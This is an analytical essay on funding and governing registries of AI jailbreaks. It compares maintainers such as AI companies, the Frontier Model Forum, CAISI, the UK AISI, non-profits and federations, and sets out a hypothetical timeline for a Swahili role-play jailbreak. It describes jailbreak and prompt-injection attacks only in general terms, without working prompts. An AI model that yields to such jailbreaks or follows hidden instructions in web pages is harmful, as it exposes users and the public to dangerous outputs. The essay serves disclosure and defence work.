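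Volunteer experts do much of the work, and some have employers who in effect donate their time. The Consortium's tax filings cover the whole organisation, so even its exact income wouldn't show what the confusables file costs. If the eight full members pay equal dues, losing one would cut the income from their dues by an eighth, which is less dangerous than CVE's dependence on a single contract.

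Maintenance at Unicode usually fails more slowly. Even when members pay their dues in full, nobody may have time to review Khmer lookalikes, which is partly why suggestions waited more than six years. No deadline forces anyone to notice the delay. But the file would stay useful for a long time even if all the money stopped, because lookalikes change slowly. With a ten-year half-life, it would lose only about 7% of its coverage in a year.

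Antivirus companies couldn't survive on slow updates. Their customers pay yearly for daily updates and can switch to a competitor if the product misses too much malware or breaks their computers. This ties the vendor's income to maintenance much more closely than a grant does. Microsoft includes Defender with Windows, so Windows sales help pay for Defender's signatures.

The same arrangement gives vendors a reason to keep their best data private. A company that published every new sample and signature immediately would be doing its rivals' research for them, so several vendors may analyse the same virus. This is wasteful, but if one vendor fails, others still maintain lists. People who can't afford a subscription depend on the antivirus software that Microsoft includes with Windows or on ClamAV, which Cisco gives away.

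Vendors share some malware samples with others who contribute their own. Members of the Real-Time Threat List, for example, must upload samples every day to get full access. This rule works well for a company with millions of customers, but a university group studying malware in one country may have few samples to offer.

### JailbreakChat and other small collections

Alex Albert started JailbreakChat in early 2023, while he was a computer science student. It quickly became useful because people were already sharing jailbreaks and the site gave them one place to compare them. Visitors supplied the prompts and voted on whether they worked, which cost almost nothing. Somebody still had to vet submissions and keep the site running, and that work stopped in 2024.

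At least some of the prompts survived in archived copies of the site, which Piet and colleagues could still use. A web archive can preserve a list for researchers, but it won't include new jailbreaks or show whether old ones still work. A company that had relied on JailbreakChat to keep its detector current would have needed another source, probably without much notice.

The site had no contract to renew and no customers to refund, so it could close without the alarm that saved CVE. Small lists can also decline while officially still running, as the WildList did when few of its named reporters were still sending samples.

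Replacing the volunteers with paid staff would cost little compared with CVE. A thousandth of the reported CVE award is $40,000, which might pay for someone to maintain a site like JailbreakChat part-time. Proper retesting would cost more. If a prompt and its answer cost one cent, running the earlier example's 400,000 prompts every month would cost $48,000 a year, not including the cost of reading the answers. An AI company could easily pay this, but a student probably couldn't.

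Bounties attract skilled people, but they pay mainly for discovery. 0DIN pays only for new jailbreaks, so a researcher can't earn a bounty by showing that an old entry has stopped working. Bounties can also bring in more reports than the maintainers have time to review, as curl found before it ended its bounty program.

A company can also maintain a public tool because it helps its main business, as NVIDIA does with garak. NVIDIA could stop maintaining garak if its priorities changed, although other people could continue from the public code if they had the time.

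| Registry or model | Payer | Rough yearly cost | What the payer wants | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | US government, through CISA | Unknown; about $40 million awarded in 2024, including related programmes | Free, vendor-neutral data under CISA's leadership | A late renewal stops new records |
| European database | European Union, through ENISA | Unknown | Vulnerability data under European control | It depends on CVE numbers, or adds a second set |
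| GCVE | CIRCL and the organisations that assign numbers | Unknown | Numbering that doesn't depend on one body | Separate organisations number the same flaw |
| Unicode confusables | Member companies, with volunteers' time | Unknown | Text that works the same way everywhere | Suggestions wait years for a reviewer |
| Commercial antivirus | Subscribers, or buyers of a bundled product | Unknown | Fast protection with few false alarms | The best data stays private |
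| Academic jailbreak datasets | Grants and universities | Unknown | New, publishable results | Updates end with the project |
| JailbreakChat | Its founder, with contributors' time | Unknown, probably small | A place to share and compare jailbreaks | The founder stops, and so does the list |
| 0DIN | Mozilla and 0DIN's customers | Unknown | New attacks before they become public | Finding attacks pays better than retesting them |

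## Who should maintain registries of AI attacks

AI companies see attacks on their models before almost anyone else, but they have reasons not to publish them. A university group can publish freely but may run out of money in two years. Every candidate has some weakness like these, so several organisations should probably share the job.

### What a maintainer needs

A good maintainer would meet five criteria:

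- It learns of attacks early. If attacks have a three-month half-life, a maintainer who hears of them a month late can cover at most about 79% of those in use.
- It can publish a weakness when the developer would rather it didn't.
- Companies and researchers trust it with dangerous prompts.
- It has enough steady income to keep its reviewers, since attacks arrive all year round.
- Another organisation can take over if it fails, which means somebody else needs a copy of the data and the right to use it.

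Some of these criteria conflict. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The forum's members are AI companies with an interest in making this argument, but it is probably right. A maintainer that published everything would receive fewer reports.

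### AI companies, alone and together

The best argument for letting each company keep its own registry is speed. A company can find a new attack in its logs and retrain a classifier without showing the prompt to anyone else. But outsiders can't check the registry, and one company may fix a jailbreak that still works on other companies' models.

Outsiders also have difficulty reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. For jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. A researcher who signs may not be free to warn another company whose model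 has the same weakness. Other developers may not answer at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might benefit if outsiders had a larger role. But his view is consistent with *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), which reports that 64% of 264 AI vendors surveyed had a channel for disclosing flaws and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

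Outside pressure can make AI companies more open about attacks. After the US government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions or cover jailbreaks that help with weapons.

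The Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, deals with part of the problem. Under their 2025 sharing agreement, members may use what they receive only for safety and security. Lawyers designed the agreement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Within about a year, members had exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

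This may well be the fastest channel for sharing an attack that works on several of the largest companies' models. The forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements, but gives no figures for how many attacks its members share or how quickly. Its members are also unlikely to let it announce that one of them has left a weakness open for three months. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek aren't members, although the forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

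### Governments and their contractors

A government institute does not sell a chatbot, and it can employ people cleared to handle secret material. It can also find attacks itself instead of waiting for reports. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting work on it.

In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposes a standing US process under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would take in reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise disclosure. They would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The severity rating would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on,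 whether it works in long conversations and on agents, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain it.

CAISI would need more money for this. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed.

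CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Fable 5 in June after officials heard about a jailbreak. Companies may therefore hesitate to report jailbreaks to CAISI. American companies might be more willing to report them to the British institute because it is further from those powers.

The same committee voted 29–0 for the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would direct NIST to run a voluntary reporting programme in consultation with CISA. The House Science Committee says the bill supports common definitions and a national database. A voluntary programme should worry companies less than a compulsory one. But NIST already can't keep up with the National Vulnerability Database, and a second database without enough reviewers would fall behind too.

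A different bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require reports to the Secretary of Commerce. Mandatory reporting could reveal incidents that companies would prefer to hide, but the law may miss jailbreaks that nobody has yet used to do harm. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes another proposed programme for the Defense Department. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI Threat Fusion Center to bring government and industry together. Unless these bodies shared their entries, each would have a record of only some attacks.

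The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that state clearinghouses are slow and that decentralised disclosure works better. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Mythos model directly to companies that defend important software. The argument is good for flaws in other people's software, which Anthropic gains by helping to fix. It is weaker for jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models, because Anthropic may prefer not to publish them and someone else has to be able to.

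A government could also pay a contractor, as CISA pays MITRE to run CVE. This model has the best record of handling many entries, because hundreds of numbering authorities share the work. The government could also, in principle, change contractors. But CVE depends on one funder, its rules probably exclude many jailbreaks, and the vendor usually decides first whether a flaw counts. In April 2026 CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. They would bring expertise, but they would also have more say over which of their own flaws get numbers.

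*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that adapting existing disclosure processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns an AI vulnerability. This seems too pessimistic. CERT/CC has already covered a jailbreak on several companies' products in a single numbered note. The note lacked test results, but better forms could supply them.

### Non-profits, universities and federations

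Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do four things:

1. Accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identities it has checked.
2. Grade every report by the same standard, with help from outside specialists.
3. Warn all affected companies and the relevant governments at once, under a limited embargo.
4. Pay and credit the researcher after the embargo, and publish statistics on each company's jailbreaks and how long it took to fix them.

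*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called in 2025 for a centre to coordinate disclosure among everyone a flaw affects. The main argument for an independent clearinghouse of this kind is that it could publish against a company's wishes. But the companies would fund its bounties. If five companies paid equal shares, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the money after an embarrassing report. Fixing the payments for several years would reduce this risk. The clearinghouse would also miss any attack that nobody reported to it.

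SAFE, the exchange proposed by an alliance that NVIDIA convened, would also be independent of any one vendor. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. Deadlines would help keep the lag short, but SAFE is mainly for incidents and near misses, so it might not cover an attack that a researcher discovers while testing a chatbot at home.

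Universities have been good at working out what a report should contain. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. MITRE's form for AI attacks had 53 fields, one of OpenAI's had seven, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Few systems asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, although people who receive reports said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

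FLARE-AI, the reporting form described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), has six required fields and produces a report that software can send to many organisations. This could save a lot of effort, since reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more, according to the paper. At its release in July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. By default it stores nothing centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. That precaution is sensible, but it means FLARE-AI sends reports to registries and is not a registry itself. Someone still has to review the reports every week, and research grants seldom pay for that.

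In a federation, many organisations would each number attacks under common rules, as GCVE's participants do for software vulnerabilities. A group in Phnom Penh could handle attacks in Khmer, which a reviewer in Washington probably couldn't read. If that group closed, the other members would continue. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes a related case for using existing industry sharing centres instead of creating one for AI.

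Duplicates would be a bigger problem than they are for software, because two groups can describe the same role-play trick in different words and there is no shared code to compare. The common rules could require each group to test a new prompt against the same reference detector before giving it a number. One careless member of a federation could also leak attacks that the others were keeping confidential.

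The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate.

| Maintainer | Sees attacks early | Can publish against a vendor | Trusted with dangerous prompts | Steady money | Replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company | Yes, on its own models | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, across six companies | Unlikely | Yes | Probably | With difficulty |
| CAISI or the UK AISI | Partly, through its own tests | Yes, if ministers or officials allow it | Mostly, but companies may fear regulation | Depends on annual politics | With difficulty |
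| Contractor on the CVE model | Only after a report | Partly | Yes | One payer | Yes, if the contract covers the data |
| Independent non-profit | Only after a report | Yes | Has to earn it | Not yet | Yes, if others hold copies |
| University group | Sometimes | Yes | Varies | Rarely | Yes, if others hold copies |
| Federation | Yes, if members report promptly | Yes, through at least some members | Varies between members | Spread across members | Yes |

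### Three layers with different owners

None of these candidates meets all five criteria, but a registry has several jobs, and each job needs only some of them. A catalogue of techniques can be six months late without much harm, while a feed of new examples is of little use unless it is fast. A test needs attacks that the companies haven't seen. This suggests three layers:

| Layer | Updates | Who could run it | Who could pay |
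|---|---|---|---|
| Public catalogue of techniques | Twice a year | MITRE, which already maintains ATLAS | Governments |
| Restricted feed of examples | Within days of a report | An independent non-profit, working with CERT/CC | Developers and detector companies, according to size, plus a public grant |
| Hidden test | New attacks every three months | The UK AISI, or another body with no part in the feed | Governments or foundations, with a budget fixed for several years |

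The feed would need the most staff. Suppose it received 50 reports a week and each took four hours to reproduce, label and compare with existing entries. Six full-time reviewers could handle 60 reports a week, leaving room for busy weeks. At $150,000 each, they would cost $900,000 a year, or $45,000 per company if 20 companies split the cost. These numbers are guesses, but even a cost several times higher would be small for a large AI company.

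Existing projects could supply parts of this. FLARE-AI could deliver reports to the feed, and the Frontier Model Forum could share attacks that its members have fixed. A federation of local groups could review attacks in languages that the central staff don't speak.

Small companies probably shouldn't all receive the prompts, because each extra recipient could leak them. The non-profit could instead train a detector on the feed for these companies to use. Hosting the detector and limiting how many prompts each user can check would be safer than offering it as a download, because attackers could practise on a downloaded copy until they got past it.

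The organisation that runs the feed should not run the test. If the feed contains 60% of the attacks in use, and a model blocks 95% of those but only 30% of the rest, the model blocks 69% of attacks overall. A test that drew its prompts from the feed would report 95%, and both the developer and the feed's managers would have reason to be pleased with that number. The result could be inflated even if nobody cheated, because people who spend all week on one collection of attacks would probably write test prompts that resemble it. The WildList created a similar overlap by giving antivirus companies and their testers the same viruses.

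The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members use shared attacks both to improve their safeguards and to evaluate their models, and the forum has used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets. This arrangement is fine for internal checks, but a customer who wants to compare two members' models needs a test that neither helped to write. Hayum's proposal raises a similar problem for CAISI, which couldn't easily receive everyone's jailbreaks and also write an independent test.

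A separate examiner shouldn't withhold a dangerous attack for months so that developers don't see it before the test. It could instead commission new attacks shortly before each round of testing, try them on every model in the same week, and then add them all to the feed. If a tester found an exceptionally dangerous attack, the examiner would have to warn the developers at once and could no longer use that attack in the test. The UK AISI's six-hour result suggests that skilled testers could produce new attacks often enough for this to work, at least against current models.

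A registry should have a plan for replacing its maintainer before it needs one. Each maintainer could deposit a weekly encrypted copy of its data with another organisation, under a contract that lets a successor use the data and keep the same entry numbers. Funders could then invite rival bids every five years. Without that copy, a failing maintainer might keep the job because nobody else had the attack prompts.

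### One attack, day by day

Suppose somebody invents a role-play jailbreak in Swahili that works on several companies' models.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inventor posts it in a chat group |
| 3 | A university group in Nairobi notices it and sends a report to the feed |
| 4 | Reviewers try it 40 times on each of ten models, and it works on four |
| 4 | The feed sends vetted developers a few examples, along with harmless Swahili stories that resemble them |
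| 5 | The feed publishes a notice that names the four models and describes the attack only as role-play |
| 7 | Three developers release updated detectors, and the fourth has sent only an automatic reply |
| 8 | A retest gives no successes in 40 tries on the three updated models and 11 in 40 on the other |
| 34 | The 30-day deadline passes, and the feed publishes the exact prompt |
| 98 | Reviewers retest all four models, 90 days after the last test |

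At one cent per prompt, the 400 tries on day 4 would cost $4. But if two Swahili speakers each spent a minute on every answer, they would need nearly seven hours apiece. Whoever runs the feed might have to use an AI judge for most answers and have people check the ones it flags as harmful, plus a sample of the rest.

The feed includes harmless stories so that a hurried update doesn't block all fiction in Swahili. Before releasing its update, each developer should test it on ordinary Swahili prompts that weren't in the feed.

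Publishing the prompt on day 34 is the hardest decision, because it puts the fourth company's users at some risk. The reviewers could still extend the deadline if the model gave exceptionally dangerous answers.

MITRE's catalogue would already have an entry for this kind of jailbreak, so MITRE might not need to add one. The examiner would leave the attack out of the next hidden test, because every developer on the feed would have seen it. But the examiner might include a new Swahili trick to find out whether developers had fixed the general weakness or only this version.

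The attack still worked for a week on the models of the three companies that responded. A week is too long if a jailbreak gives a capable attacker the missing step in making a weapon, so developers also need safeguards that work before anyone has reported the attack.

### How outsiders could tell whether a registry is current

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed statistics would show how often researchers break each model, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long the fixes take. These mostly measure the developers. Five other figures would show whether the registry itself is keeping up:

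| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median lag | Days from first known use to an entry in the feed | It leaves out reports that are still waiting |
| Share of newly seen attacks already covered | Collect recent attacks from elsewhere and see how many match an existing technique | The outside sources may be ones the registry already watches |
| False positive rate on fresh harmless traffic | Run a detector trained on the registry on last month's harmless prompts | The prompts may all be ordinary English |
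| Share of entries retested in 90 days | Count the entries with a recent test date | One try on one model may count as a retest |
| Age of the backlog | Find the median and greatest age of unreviewed reports | The maintainer can close old reports without reading them |

A registry could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If 80 of 100 reports became entries in four days and the other 20 had been waiting for 200 days, the median lag would be four days. The problem would show up only in the age of the backlog. But that figure is easy to manipulate too. When NIST marked its old unenriched records "Not Scheduled", a measure that counted only scheduled work would have improved immediately.

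The measured lag also depends on who looks for the first use. In the Swahili example it appears to be four days. If a developer searched its logs and found that someone had used the same trick nine days before the chat-group post, the true lag would be 13 days. The feed's maintainers could ask developers to run this search for every confirmed attack and return only the date, which would reveal nothing about their users.

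Measuring the false positive rate takes a large sample. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, a test on 3,000 harmless prompts would produce about three false alarms, though the count could easily be one or six by chance. A test on 100,000 would produce about 100, give or take 20.

The hidden test's examiner is well placed to measure the feed's coverage, because it could check how many of the techniques in each new batch of attacks were already in the feed before handing the batch over. Coverage would probably be lower than for everyday attacks, since the testers would be trying to find new techniques, but a steady fall would be a clear warning.

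The feed's operator should publish these figures every month, and someone else should check them at least once a year.

### Attacks can be varied endlessly

Some people think a registry is the wrong tool for AI because an attacker can always write another prompt. Hayum explains that a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no set of examples teaches this perfectly. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and excludes them from its vulnerability disclosure programme. On this view, developers should make models generally robust instead of fixing individual attacks.

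Events in 2026 give this view some support. In January Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours had produced no universal jailbreak against its latest defences. The next month the UK AISI developed a more powerful automated attack method, and in April it broke GPT-5.5 in six hours. These results involve different companies' systems, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that general hardening can make attacks much harder to find and that a new method can quickly undo some of the progress.

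Attacks can be reworded endlessly, but a registry doesn't need an entry for every version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did by retraining a detector. Maintaining a registry that records techniques and supplies training examples is therefore fairly manageable.

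The objection is much stronger when the attacker can invent new techniques. If inventing one takes six hours, and the feed and the developers need seven days to block each one, the attacker could have 28 techniques before the first stopped working. No realistic registry would keep up. A registry would still protect against people who copy jailbreaks from forums, who were probably the majority of attackers in 2023. AI tools may since have made inventing an attack nearly as easy as copying one. FAR.AI's cheap automated attacks are an example, although they recombined known techniques, many of which a good registry would contain.

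Robustness and registries also depend on each other. Developers need real attacks to train a more robust model, and new ones to test whether the training worked. When a developer removes a weakness altogether, as Revive did with its usernames, nobody needs to list attacks on it. For example, an assistant without permission to send email can't email a private document to a stranger, even if a web page contains hidden instructions to do so.

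The hidden test would help funders decide how much to spend on each approach. If models blocked nearly all the techniques in the feed but only a third of the examiner's new ones, round after round, a faster feed would do little good, and additional money should go to research on general robustness. If a few examples from the feed also helped models resist techniques that nobody had listed, the registry would be worth expanding.
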